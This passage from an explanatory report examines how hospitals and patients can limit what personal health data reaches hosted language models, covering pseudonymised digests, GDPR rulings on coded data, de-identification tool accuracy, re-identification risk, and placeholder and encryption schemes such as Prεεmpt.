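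A harder task might have shown a clearer difference between the local and hosted models. When the team asked for the type of ILD from seven categories, accuracy fell to 91.1% for the larger local model and 88.0% for the smaller. The team did not test any hosted model on that question, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, a hospital would lose by using a local one. The answers to the yes/no questions were also in the notes. Maria's question about ibuprofen requires knowledge of drug interactions that her note would not contain, and a small model is more likely to lack it.

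Workum and colleagues had preferred local hosting in January 2025 but thought it was often infeasible because it was expensive and open models could perform worse than proprietary ones. The Stanford result answers the performance objection for simple extraction, but local hosting is still expensive.

### Sending numbers instead of notes

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system for cardiac intensive care, designed at the University of Alberta, that sends far less to a hosted model. Software inside the hospital reads heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and calculates the patient's risk of deteriorating every five minutes. If the risk passes a threshold, the system asks Anthropic's Claude to write a three-sentence alert for the chart.

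The prompt contains the risk score, the threshold and the five measurements that affected the score most, with a number for how much each raised or lowered it. It includes no notes or other free text. Leaving out free text also protects the system from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read.

The prompt contains a salted digest, such as "pt-c5ec64213962", instead of the patient's identifier. To create it, the hospital's software joins the identifier to a secret string, the salt, and puts both through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length code that nobody can reverse. If the software didn't add the salt, an outsider could hash every possible record number and look for a match. The same patient always gets the same digest, so staff can trace her alerts in the audit logs.

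Boulanger calls this pseudonymisation because the hospital can still trace the digest back to the patient. It holds the salt and the patient list, so it can recompute every digest and find the match. Data is anonymous only if nobody has a realistic way to trace it to a person, and here the lactate result is still about a particular woman in a particular bed. Boulanger writes that replacing her identifier "reduces exposure without removing any obligation". Before live use, a hospital would still need an agreement with the provider on retention and training, confirmation of the country where the model runs, and a privacy impact assessment under provincial law. None of these was in place for the study, which generated its 180 test alerts from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records.

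The design loses little by limiting what it sends, because the hospital's own software has already done the medical calculation. If Claude is unavailable, a fixed template writes the alert, and a hospital that prefers to send nothing can always use the template. Claude did better than the template in the paper's worked example. The template listed a blood pressure trend as a main cause of the high risk score, but the trend had lowered the score, and Claude left it out. Boulanger notes that a corrected template would avoid this error. No clinician has yet judged the quality of the alerts.

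A sparse prompt gives the model too little information to catch mistakes in it. An early version of the software described every change in a blood test as "rising", so the prompt sent to Claude listed a falling level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, as rising. A doctor's note might have exposed the error, but the prompt didn't include one. Claude also copied the digest into the alert, where a filter for invented numbers mistook its digits for false clinical values. Boulanger has since corrected both faults.

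*HealthProcessAI* (Illueca-Fernandez, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish tool of the same name that goes further and sends the hosted model only a matrix of how patients move between states such as infection and sepsis. A table that summarises many patients reveals much less about any one of them, but it cannot help a nurse decide how to care for a particular patient.

### Whether coded text is still personal data

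Boulanger looks at the digest from the hospital's side. The provider has neither the salt nor the patient list, so it might argue that it holds only numbers that don't identify anyone. This argument is important in Europe because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, sided with them, but a lower court annulled the Supervisor's decision in 2023. The EU's Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025, according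 to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that, under the ruling, whether coded data is personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The same file can therefore be personal data for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. But the court assessed the duty to inform people of their data's recipients from the sender's viewpoint at the time of collection, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) points out. A European hospital that plans to send coded notes to a provider would have to tell its patients, even if the provider could not identify them.

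The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has since proposed a rule that would defeat the provider's argument in most hospital contracts. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company that processes data for a customer has to judge whether the data is personal from the customer's perspective. If the data is personal for the customer, it is personal for the contractor too, whether or not the contractor has the key. An independent research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself what to do with them may judge from its own perspective.

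A provider that only answers the hospital's prompts is a contractor in this sense, so Maria's note would remain personal data on its servers even with a digest in place of her name. The provider would have to secure the note, report breaches to the hospital and follow the GDPR's rules on sending data outside the EU. The EDPB reasons that organisations could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing. A provider that used the notes for its own purposes, such as training, could argue that identifiability should be judged from its own perspective, but it would have to show that it could not identify anyone from pages of clinical detail.

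The EDPB's rule about contractors is not settled law. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026, and its consultation closed on 30 October. It derived the rule from the GDPR's purpose, and a court could read the regulation differently.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, has already rejected a company's attempt to rely on the SRB ruling. On 23 September 2026 it fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over a database covering a million patients of 800 family doctors, Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*. IQVIA had removed the names, given each patient a code and called the result anonymous. The Garante found that IQVIA could not claim to be only a recipient of the data, because it had chosen and paid for the software that extracted the records and used the database for its own business. IQVIA has 120 days to rebuild the system or let the doctors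 anonymise the records themselves, according to Rijo (2026) in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, and has reserved the right to appeal.

Each patient's code had stayed the same over the years, so it linked their diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, along with their birth year, sex and location. The Garante held that hashing an identifier makes it unreadable but leaves the patient's record as unique as before. The Canadian digest also stays the same from one alert to the next, although it links a few numbers instead of a medical history. A hospital could avoid this linking by sending a new random reference with each alert and keeping the list that connects the references to itself.

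IQVIA's software had also copied the doctors' free-text fields without filtering them. The database, which the company had described as anonymous, held names, tax codes, addresses or other direct identifiers for 3,370 patients, about one in 300.

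## Removing identifiers from clinical notes, and recognising patients without them

The names and tax codes in IQVIA's database came from free text, where identifiers are hard to find. Software can delete the name field from a structured record, but in a doctor's note it has to recognise a name from the words around it, even if the doctor abbreviated or misspelt it. Hospitals use de-identification software to prepare notes for research, and the same software can clean a note before it goes to a hosted model.

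### Three kinds of detector

Consider one line of an invented nursing note:

> Mrs Keller seen by Dr May at STA on 3 May, MRN 4471902. Parkinson's excluded.

A careful editor would remove the patient's name, the doctor's name, the local abbreviation for St Anne's, the date and the medical record number. "Parkinson's" looks like a surname but has to stay because it names a disease.

The oldest detectors use dictionaries and patterns like the ones Stanford ran on its lung notes. A dictionary, or gazetteer, lists known surnames, first names and places. Dictionaries and patterns are fast and predictable, but neither takes the meaning of the sentence into account. A detector with the surname Parkinson in its dictionary would also remove the word from "Parkinson's disease", so developers add lists of words to keep. Neither method would catch STA unless someone at the hospital had added it.

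Trained taggers are neural networks that label each word as a name, a date, a place or ordinary text. They learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They use context, so "Dr" before "May" helps them distinguish the doctor's name from the month.

A tagger can fail badly on notes unlike those it was trained on. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites a 2023 comparison by Callandra Moore and colleagues on intensive-care nursing notes. One tagger, trained on a widely used collection of annotated hospital records called i2b2, found only 39% of the names, while dictionary tools found 97%. The developers of deid, a well-known dictionary tool, had built some of its lists from these same notes, which gives tools of that kind an advantage on them.

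Taggers do very well on notes similar to those they were trained on. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained small taggers on 1,000 discharge summaries and tested them on others from the same collection. The taggers found 99% of the identifiers, and 99% of what they flagged was correct. They processed 1,500 to 2,500 words a second, compared with 8 to 10 for language models with more than 70 billion parameters. But performance dropped substantially when the team filled the notes with names and addresses from other cultures, including Mandarin and Hindi ones. Retraining the taggers improved the results, but a patient with an unfamiliar name would get less protection until the hospital did this.

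A language model needs no annotated notes, because the hospital can describe the task in ordinary words and mention that STA is a hospital. The model has to run locally or under a contract like Stanford's, since a hosted model would receive the names it was asked to remove. Language models can also reword a note or invent text, so software has to check their output.

### A layered detector on hospital notes

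These detectors miss different identifiers, so developers combine them. Valentin Burkin, an independent researcher, released DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit, and published his evaluation of it in November 2026. DeidSharp runs its detectors in parallel and removes every passage that any of them flags. If one detector crashes, the program returns nothing, because a crash could otherwise look like a note with no identifiers.

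Its language model is Google's Gemma 4 26B, which runs on one workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. The model reads the note in overlapping pieces and lists the identifiers it finds, but never rewrites the note. The program then searches the original note for each listed item and ignores any that aren't there. Fixed rules also drop listed items that Safe Harbor allows in the note, such as ages under 90.

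Burkin tested DeidSharp on nursing notes and discharge summaries from one Boston hospital. The nursing notes already contained realistic fake identifiers. In the discharge summaries, earlier curators had replaced each identifier with a blank, and he filled the blanks with invented names, dates and places. He split each collection in half by patient, tuned the detectors on one half and reported results on the other. The halves used for the reported results contained 889 identifiers in 1,307 nursing notes and 29,023 in 494 discharge summaries.

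Recall is the share of identifiers that the software finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are identifiers. Burkin's scorer counts an identifier as found if the software removes any part of it, so deleting "Maria" from "Maria Keller" would count as finding the whole name.

| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
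|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, recall first (patterns, tagger, language model) | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp, precision first (patterns, language model) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| DeidSharp without a language model | 88.3% | 43.0% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| deid (patterns and dictionaries, with its own lists) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
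| Philter (patterns and dictionaries) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained tagger) | 32.8% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

The recall-first version missed 10 of the 889 identifiers in the nursing notes. Nearly half of what it flagged was ordinary text, but the notes contain so few identifiers that this was only 0.57% of their ordinary text. Its lead over deid was too small to be statistically reliable, even though deid dates from 2008 and uses no neural network.

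The 21-point lead over the Stanford/Penn tagger on discharge summaries comes almost entirely from blanks whose type wasn't clear from the surrounding text. Burkin filled these with names, and they made up 44% of the identifiers. Stanford/Penn found 41% of them but more than 99% of the rest. Real notes might contain fewer such names. Philter's 99.4% also overstates its performance, because it removed only 83% of the characters in those identifiers.

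Burkin wrote down four predictions before the final run, and all four were correct, but he already knew the results of earlier runs. He had also tuned DeidSharp on notes like these, while the other tools ran with their standard settings.

His log of failed configurations may be more useful to a hospital than the winning scores:

- When he asked the language model to check its own findings, it threw out a quarter of the true identifiers. Recall fell from 95.7% to 71.1%, and precision rose by about three points.
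- The same model worked better as a check on the tagger's findings, but it rejected real hospital and ward names until he stopped it from judging places.
- Adding a census dictionary of names and places next to the language model raised recall from 96.3% to 96.7% and cut precision from 71.7% to 51.7%.
- A general-purpose name recogniser, trained on ordinary text, added two points of recall to the clinical tagger and reduced precision from 55% to 5%.

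### What recall means for a note with 20 identifiers

De-identification software with 95% recall leaves an average of one identifier in a note that contains 20. If it misses each identifier independently with the same probability, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Recall | Average number left out of 20 | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
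| 98% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

The software would need a recall of about 99.7% to remove every identifier from 95% of such notes. Twenty identifiers is also a modest number for one note, since Burkin's discharge summaries averaged 59. His recall-first version left nearly three identifiers per summary, but only ten in all 1,307 nursing notes.

Misses are not really independent. A tool that doesn't recognise STA will miss it every time it appears, so misses cluster in some notes and more notes are fully cleaned than the table suggests. The best check is to count the fully cleaned notes. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for emergency notes from Bordeaux University Hospital. The best model, a version of Mistral 7B trained on the hospital's own notes,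 fully cleaned 93.3% of the notes that contained identifiers, but those notes had only about two identifiers each. At the same rate per identifier, it would fully clean only about half of the notes with 20.

Recall gives every missed identifier the same weight, although a leftover name such as "Keller" is much more serious than a leftover date such as "3 May". When the Bordeaux team counted only names, the model fully cleaned 99.2% of the notes. Four notes out of 3,000 still contained a name, and in three of them it belonged to a member of staff.

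### Identifiers that the reference labels missed

All these figures depend on reference labels, the identifiers that human readers marked in the test notes. If the readers missed an identifier, software's score does not fall when it misses it too, and removing it counts as an error, as if the software had removed ordinary text.

In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models with two purpose-built de-identification systems, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII. They used 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. With a prompt that listed HIPAA's 18 categories of identifier, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of the marked identifiers, while TiDE found 75.9% and OpenMed 80.1%. TiDE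 normally also receives a list of each patient's known details, but the team withheld it so that every system had the same input.

Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were names that only mean something locally, such as "TCH" for the hospital or "Mark Wallace Tower" for a building. The team added a second prompt that described these local identifiers, and the 61 misses fell to 13. The new prompt also made the model remove more clinical text, so precision dropped from 88.1% to 80.7%. A third prompt added examples of what to keep, such as laboratory values and drug doses. Precision rose to 82.9%, and recall fell slightly, from 97.5% to 96.9%.

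Across the notes, the models removed 414 passages that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, covering 22 local terms, and judged all 49 to be identifiers. The team then marked those terms wherever they appeared in the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On these ten notes, the HIPAA-only prompt's score fell from 97.2% with the old labels to 84.7% with the new ones, while the two prompts with local terms scored about 98% with the new labels. For a note with 20 identifiers, that drop cuts the chance of removing all of them from 57% to 4%, if misses are independent.

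The ten notes overstate the problem, because the team chose those where the models and the labels disagreed most. The models had also proposed the new labels, which favours the models, and the team had written the local prompts after studying mistakes in the same 100 notes. Another hospital would have to find its own abbreviations, but it could start with little effort by having a person review the text that a language model removes and the labels do not mark.

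Palacios and colleagues also tried 14 arrangements in which models checked or voted on each other's work, and none had a better balance of recall and precision than one pass with a good prompt. This agrees with Burkin's failed self-check and suggests that a second pass has no information the first one lacked.

The team sent the notes to hosted models through Amazon's cloud, under an agreement that ruled out retention and training. Hiding "TCH" from that provider would achieve little, because the request comes from the hospital's own account. Hiding it matters more when the cleaned notes go to other researchers.

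### Clinical facts lost to over-removal

A missed identifier can expose a patient, so developers usually favour recall and accept that the software will remove some ordinary text. This is harmless when the word is "the", but if the software removed "clopidogrel" from Maria's medication list, a model would give the same poor advice as when she left the drug out herself.

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) studied how de-identification tools' wrong removals affect the clinical content of 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 American discharge summaries. They randomly sampled 500 wrong removals from each tool. A computer scientist and a physician decided whether each one changed a clinically relevant fact, and physicians rated how serious the change was.

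| Notes | Tool | Tokens wrongly removed | Changed a clinical fact (of 500) | Rated high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 22 | 15 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 10 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,404 | 89 | 67 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 218 |
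| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 70B | 50,158 | 252 | 195 |

In the letters, Llama damaged about two facts per letter and the other tools about four each, by a rough estimate that multiplies each tool's total errors by the share that changed a fact. Llama's share was higher (18%, against 3% and 4%), but it made far fewer errors. The other tools' shares are probably low because the labels did not count doctors' and clinics' names as identifiers, so many of the removals counted as errors were harmless. The same calculation for the discharge summaries gives about 4 damaged facts per summary for ClinicalBERT, 13 for Llama and 14 for Deidentify. ClinicalBERT had an advantage there because it was trained on the same collection.

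The discharge-summary figures are alarming, but they measure words removed from long documents that often state the same fact more than once. Aghakasiri and colleagues also had a language model compare each passage before and after cleaning. By that measure, all the tools kept around 95% of the clinical content in the Alberta letters. The team did not ask a model medical questions about the cleaned notes, so neither figure measures how much worse a hosted model's answer would be.

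### How many people match

Even if the software removes every identifier on the Safe Harbor list, the note can still describe only one person. Privacy researchers measure this with k, the number of people who match a given combination of details. The details identify the person if k is 1, while a k of 5 gives someone who knows nothing else a one in five chance of picking the right person.

In the invented example of St Anne's, two women of 67 had a stent in the right month, so k is 2. Only one of them takes tenofovir, so including that detail reduces k to 1. If Maria removes the hospital's name, patients elsewhere could also match. If there are a thousand hospitals of the same size and one in 500 of the matching women takes tenofovir, 2,000 women match on age and month, but only four match on all three details. Finding those four would require the records of all thousand hospitals.

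The value of k therefore depends on what the observer already knows. A provider that receives notes from a hospital's account knows which hospital sent them, so the relevant group is that hospital's patients, not the whole country's. Even a large k doesn't always hide a diagnosis. If all five women who match on age, hospital and month have HIV, an observer learns Maria's diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

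In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that sex, full birth date and five-digit zip code alone could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Safe Harbor therefore removes the exact birth date and at least the last two digits of the zip code. In 2013 Sweeney compared newspaper stories with hospital discharge data from Washington State, which listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no names or addresses. She uniquely matched 35 of the 81 patients named in the stories.

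### The critique of Safe Harbor

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that no editing can make a clinical note both useful and fully anonymous, because the medical content that makes it useful also helps identify the patient. Where and how people live affects their illnesses and habits, which the note still records after the address is deleted. In their example, a reader would infer that a pregnant patient who loves dressage is an adult woman, probably from a wealthy area.

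They tested this with 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system. They cleaned the notes with Philter and trained BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, tiny by current standards, to guess six facts about each patient or visit: sex, borough, the note's year, the note's month, whether the area was rich or poor, and whether the insurance was public or private. BERT beat chance on all six, even after training on only 1,000 notes, and guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

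The model also predicted which borough a patient lived in, using the diagnosis alone, the cleaned note or the original note. Its score is roughly the chance that it ranks a patient who lives in a borough above one who doesn't, so 50% is guessing. It scored 58.6% with the diagnosis alone, 78.4% with the cleaned note and 82.8% with the original. Cleaning had removed little of the information the model could use to guess where a patient lived.

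The team then tested whether it could combine the six guesses to pick out the right person from the hospital's patient list. At best, it identified 0.34% of patients correctly, against 0.0091% for always guessing the most common value. In a test group of about 17,000 patients, that is around 58 people instead of one or two.

Defenders of de-identification can accept these numbers and still dispute the conclusion. The simulated attacker had the complete patient list, including the date of each note and the patient's insurance, neither of which a stranger with a voter roll would have. The attacker also had thousands of identified notes from the same hospital to learn from. Because the last step picked at random from all the patients who matched, an attacker would have 17,000 names and no way to tell which 58 were right.

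The experiment also doesn't separate what the critique calls unavoidable from ordinary software error. Burkin's tests show that Philter misses identifiers, and a remaining street or clinic name would help a model guess the borough. Only the diagnosis-only version excludes such leftovers, and its result of 58.6% is much closer to guessing. Safe Harbor also lets a note keep some of the six facts, such as the patient's sex and the year.

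Jiang and colleagues multiply their rate by the 278 million people who live in American cities and warn that over 800,000 could be exposed. Their rate can't be applied to a population that large, because a longer list would contain more people who match each combination of the same six details, so the chance of picking the right one would fall.

They answer other objections well. They used a small model and let it pick at random, whereas a determined attacker could use a much stronger one and search social media to narrow down the group. Risk also varies between patients, so an average of 0.34% may hide a much higher risk for someone with a rare disease. Dorémus and colleagues, who build de-identification software, likewise say that complete anonymity cannot be achieved because every clinical history is unique, and they describe their own goal as pseudonymisation.

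An attacker's prior knowledge made a similar difference in a study of another danger, that a model trained on patient notes might reveal their contents. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 notes that still contained identifiers. When the prompt contained only details that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and marital status, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt contained the patient's name, birth date, last visit, doctor and clinic, which a household member could read off an appointment reminder, the model's output distinguished patients with HIV from those without it with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The score for abortion was 0.91.

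The law also requires more than removing the 18 listed items. Under the actual-knowledge condition, which Epstein Becker Green's law firm note *Erosion of Anonymity* also cites, a hospital that knows it treated the only local patient with a certain disease can't rely on the list, but it can use the expert route instead. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that Safe Harbor reduces a hospital's legal risk because it is set by law. That helps explain why hospitals still like it, but is little evidence of how well it protects patients.

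Jiang and colleagues would keep de-identification as one safeguard among several. They recommend stricter access to riskier data, regular audits, and telling patients that de-identification lowers the risk but does not guarantee anonymity. For a hospital that sends notes to a hosted model, this supports using both a contract and a detector.

### The motivated intruder

If the details left in a note after names are removed can identify someone, software could look for risky combinations of details as well as names. Grötzner and Tippe built a gateway that tries to do this, described in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026). The title refers to the UK data protection regulator's motivated intruder test, which asks whether a competent person with the internet, public records and AI tools, but no special access, could identify the subject.

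The gateway is a language model with written rules based on the GDPR and German trade-secret law. It first deletes sensitive details that the request does not need. It replaces others with consistent fictional ones or broader terms, so "TU Berlin" becomes "a German technical university". The model then estimates k, the number of people who fit the remaining details, and blanks out details if k is below five. Finally, it rereads the whole text for combinations of details it missed.

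Grötzner and Tippe compared the gateway with Microsoft's Presidio, which uses patterns and a general-purpose name recogniser, on 127 prompts. Of these, 75 came from public collections, 25 were synthetic and full of personal data, and 27 were hard cases such as long requests for career advice. The gateway removed all the stand-alone personal identifiers, while Presidio removed 52.6%. For trade secrets that a reader could infer only from context, the gateway removed 89.9% and Presidio 3.1%. On the hard cases, the share of personal data that the gateway removed fell to 81.6%.

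They also had people compare a hosted model's answers to the original prompts with its answers to the cleaned ones. A severe loss means that the answer became generic, wrong or a refusal.

| Prompts | Gateway: severe loss | Presidio: severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 127 | 18.1% | 22.0% |
| Public collections (75) | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| Synthetic, dense personal data (25) | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| Hard cases (27) | 14.8% | 40.7% |

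The gateway did worse on the synthetic prompts because of what Grötzner and Tippe call the semantic coupling limit. In one prompt, a user asked for help with error code ACT_005 in the program PhotoMaster Pro X. The gateway hid the program's name but kept the code, which means nothing without the program, so the answer was useless. Grötzner and Tippe argue that when a question depends on two specific details together, hiding either one ruins the answer, so the user can't have both strong privacy and a good answer.

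Medical questions often have this form. Whether Maria can take ibuprofen depends on how it interacts with clopidogrel and tenofovir, and replacing "tenofovir" with "an antiviral" would lose the kidney warning. But the limit is less strict than the error code suggests, because her earlier alternative, "a medicine that can harm the kidneys", hides the drug's name and keeps what matters for this question. Choosing that phrase required knowing why the drug mattered, and a gateway would need the same medical knowledge.

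Defenders of ordinary de-identification can point out that nobody in this study tried to identify a real person. A language model estimated k, and human reviewers disagreed on whether one hard case, a doctoral student in Germany working on industrial cybersecurity, matched one person or more than five. The widest gap in the results was for trade secrets, which Presidio was not built to find. Presidio also ran with its standard settings, and none of the test prompts was a clinical note.

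The gateway is supposed to run on the user's side, but the three local models the researchers tried, all under 20 billion parameters, could not reliably detect health details implied only by context. The researchers used Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in, so the full prompts still went to a provider. Each prompt took 14 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio. The local models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

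Grötzner and Tippe themselves doubt that the gateway suits patient records, where almost no leakage is acceptable and a rule that deletes every match is easier to defend than a model's estimate. The gateway also allows a reader to learn a medical condition, as long as the reader cannot tell whose it is. If Maria sent the cleaned message from an account in her own name, the provider would know both the condition and whose it is.

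## Replacing sensitive values and restoring them in the answer: Prεεmpt and HERALD

Grötzner and Tippe's gateway changes a message, and the user gets an answer about the changed version. If Maria's device keeps a record of its changes, it can put the original details back into the answer before she reads it.

The simplest way to do this uses placeholders. Software on the device finds the sensitive details, replaces each one with a label, and keeps a table of the replacements:

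| Placeholder | Original |
|---|---|
| NAME_1 | Maria Keller |
| HOSPITAL_1 | St Anne's |

The device then sends this message:

> I am NAME_1, 67. I had a stent put in at HOSPITAL_1 three months ago and take aspirin, clopidogrel and tenofovir. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?

If the model suggests that NAME_1 call the heart clinic at HOSPITAL_1, the device looks up both labels and shows Maria her own name and her hospital's. The message the provider receives contains neither name, and the advice is just as good because it doesn't depend on them.

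### Where placeholders fail

Any detail the detector misses goes to the provider unchanged, so the recall figures for clinical notes matter here too. If Maria signs off as "M. Keller" and the detector catches only the full name at the top, the provider still receives her surname.

The model may also alter a placeholder, for example by writing "Hospital 1" or translating the label into German. A search for HOSPITAL_1 would then miss it, and Maria would see the altered label in her answer instead of the hospital's name. The provider would learn nothing more.

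For medical questions, the most serious failure occurs when the model has to reason about the hidden value. Replacing tenofovir with DRUG_3 loses the kidney warning, as replacing it with "an antiviral" would, and restoring the name can make the answer misleading. The model might write that aspirin and clopidogrel raise the risk of bleeding and that DRUG_3 is probably fine. Maria would then read that tenofovir is probably fine, as if the model had considered that drug.

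### Prεεmpt: encrypting names and blurring numbers

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no table and still lets the model reason about numbers. It runs on the user's device or on an organisation's server for its staff. Each user receives a secret key at registration and chooses the privacy budget, ε. For every message, a detector labels the sensitive items by type, such as name, age or salary. Prεεmpt then handles each item according to whether the model needs its value or only its form.

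A model can draft a letter to Maria Keller using any name in place of hers. For names, phone numbers, social security numbers and similar items, Prεεmpt uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a value into another valid value of the same type. For nine-digit numbers, the encryption key determines which number replaces each one, and no two share a replacement. In an example that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues added for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, the social security number 055-46-6168 becomes 569-83-4469. Anyone with the key can recover the original, but without it the result looks like any other social security number.

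To encrypt names, the team first turns them into numbers, using a list of 1,000 first names and a list of 1,000 surnames. Suppose Maria is entry 412 on the first list and Keller is entry 087 on the second. Together they make 412087, which might encrypt to 950316. If entry 950 is Ingrid and entry 316 is Moreau, the provider sees the name Ingrid Moreau. When the answer mentions Ingrid Moreau, the device converts the name back to 950316, decrypts it to 412087 and writes "Maria Keller".

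Realistic false names also help hide a real name that the detector missed, because the provider can't easily tell them apart. A real name among labels like NAME_1 would stand out. But the encryption ignores sex, so it could replace Maria with a man's name, and a model that infers the patient's sex from the name might then give the wrong advice.

The device can reverse every replacement with the key, so it doesn't have to store a table of the user's secrets that grows with each message. It can also restore answers in any order, long after it sent the questions. Unusual names weaken this advantage, because a name that isn't on the lists replaces the last entry, and the device would have to remember that change to restore the name later.

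Encryption would not work for Maria's age, because 67 might become 23 and the model would answer for a young woman. Prεεmpt instead applies metric differential privacy, which replaces a number with one that is probably close to it. The device picks an age i between 10 and 99 with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε · |x − i| / 2)

where x is the true age. Because the formula halves ε, the team's setting of 1 gives the same noise as the first section's example with ε at 0.5, so the device usually sends an age within three years of the true one. If it picks 69, the model's advice about ibuprofen should be the same.

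Prεεmpt divides ε equally among the numbers in a message. If Maria also gave her height, her weight and a kidney test result, each of the four numbers would get a budget of 0.25, and the average error in her age would rise from about two years to almost eight. The effect of an error also depends on the unit. An error of eight kilograms in her weight might change a dose slightly. Doctors check the kidneys by measuring creatinine, a waste product that is normally about 1 milligram per decilitre, so an error of eight would suggest kidney failure. Someone would therefore have to set a sensible scale for each test.

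Some numbers also depend on one another. If Maria wrote that she was 67 and born in 1959, adding noise to each number separately could make her 69 and born in 1962. Users can add a "helper string" that states how the numbers are related. Prεεmpt then uses the whole privacy budget for the age and calculates a matching birth year. In the prototype, users have to write the helper string themselves, although the team suggests that a local model could do it.

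The device cannot remove the noise afterwards, so any age in the answer stays false. By default, the device also decrypts every name it finds in the answer, including names that were never encrypted. If the detector mistook "Parkinson's" in the answer for a surname, Maria could read about a disease that doesn't exist. Giving Prεεmpt the original message prevents this, because it then restores only the items that appeared in that message.

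### What Prεεmpt guarantees

The team defines privacy as a game. An adversary writes two messages with the same structure, receives the sanitised version of one of them, picked at random, and guesses which it was. The adversary's advantage is twice the probability of guessing correctly, minus one, which gives 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly. The team proves that if the two messages differ only in encrypted items, the advantage is negligible for any adversary with realistic computing power.

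For messages that also differ in numbers, the theorem limits the advantage to e^(l·ε) plus a negligible amount, where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two messages. This limit has no effect, because e^(l·ε) is at least 1 and an advantage cannot exceed 1, so the theorem would hold even if the device sent every number unchanged.

The useful guarantee for numbers is metric differential privacy, which the team proves separately. With ε at 1, an observer who initially thought 67 and 70 equally likely could become at most 95% confident that the age was 67. The actual figure is the 82% given in the first section. The guaranteed limit is higher because the proof also covers ages near 10 and 99, where the noise has less room. To protect ages up to ten years apart with an overall budget of 1, the team advises setting ε to 0.1 per year. Maria's age would then be wrong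 by about 14 years on average, too much for most medical questions.

The theorem also assumes that the detector finds every sensitive item. The conference paper adds a version for imperfect detectors, in which the adversary is given the items the detector missed.

### What the tests measured

The team tested Prεεmpt on four tasks, with ε set to 1 wherever it added noise in the results below.

| Task | What Prεεmpt hid | Result |
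|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences into German and French (GPT-4o) | Names, ages, sums of money | Similarity to a reference translation fell by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| 50 questions about short texts on personal finances and online orders (GPT-4) | Names, card numbers, balances and similar details | All correct |
| Questions about summaries of books and films (GPT-4o) | Characters' names | Similarity of 0.934 to the model's answers about the original text |
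| Calculations from company financial reports (GPT-4o) | All figures except years | Median error of 4.1%, against 0% with the original figures |

In the story test, similarity fell to 0.523 without restoration, compared with about 0.15 for an unrelated answer. The detector found 92% of the characters' names. Each summary had about eight names, so if misses were independent, only about half of the summaries would have reached the model with every name hidden.

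The effect of noise on accuracy is clearest in the financial task, because every error in a figure carries into the calculation. The median error was 40% with ε at 0.1 and 2.4% with ε at 2.

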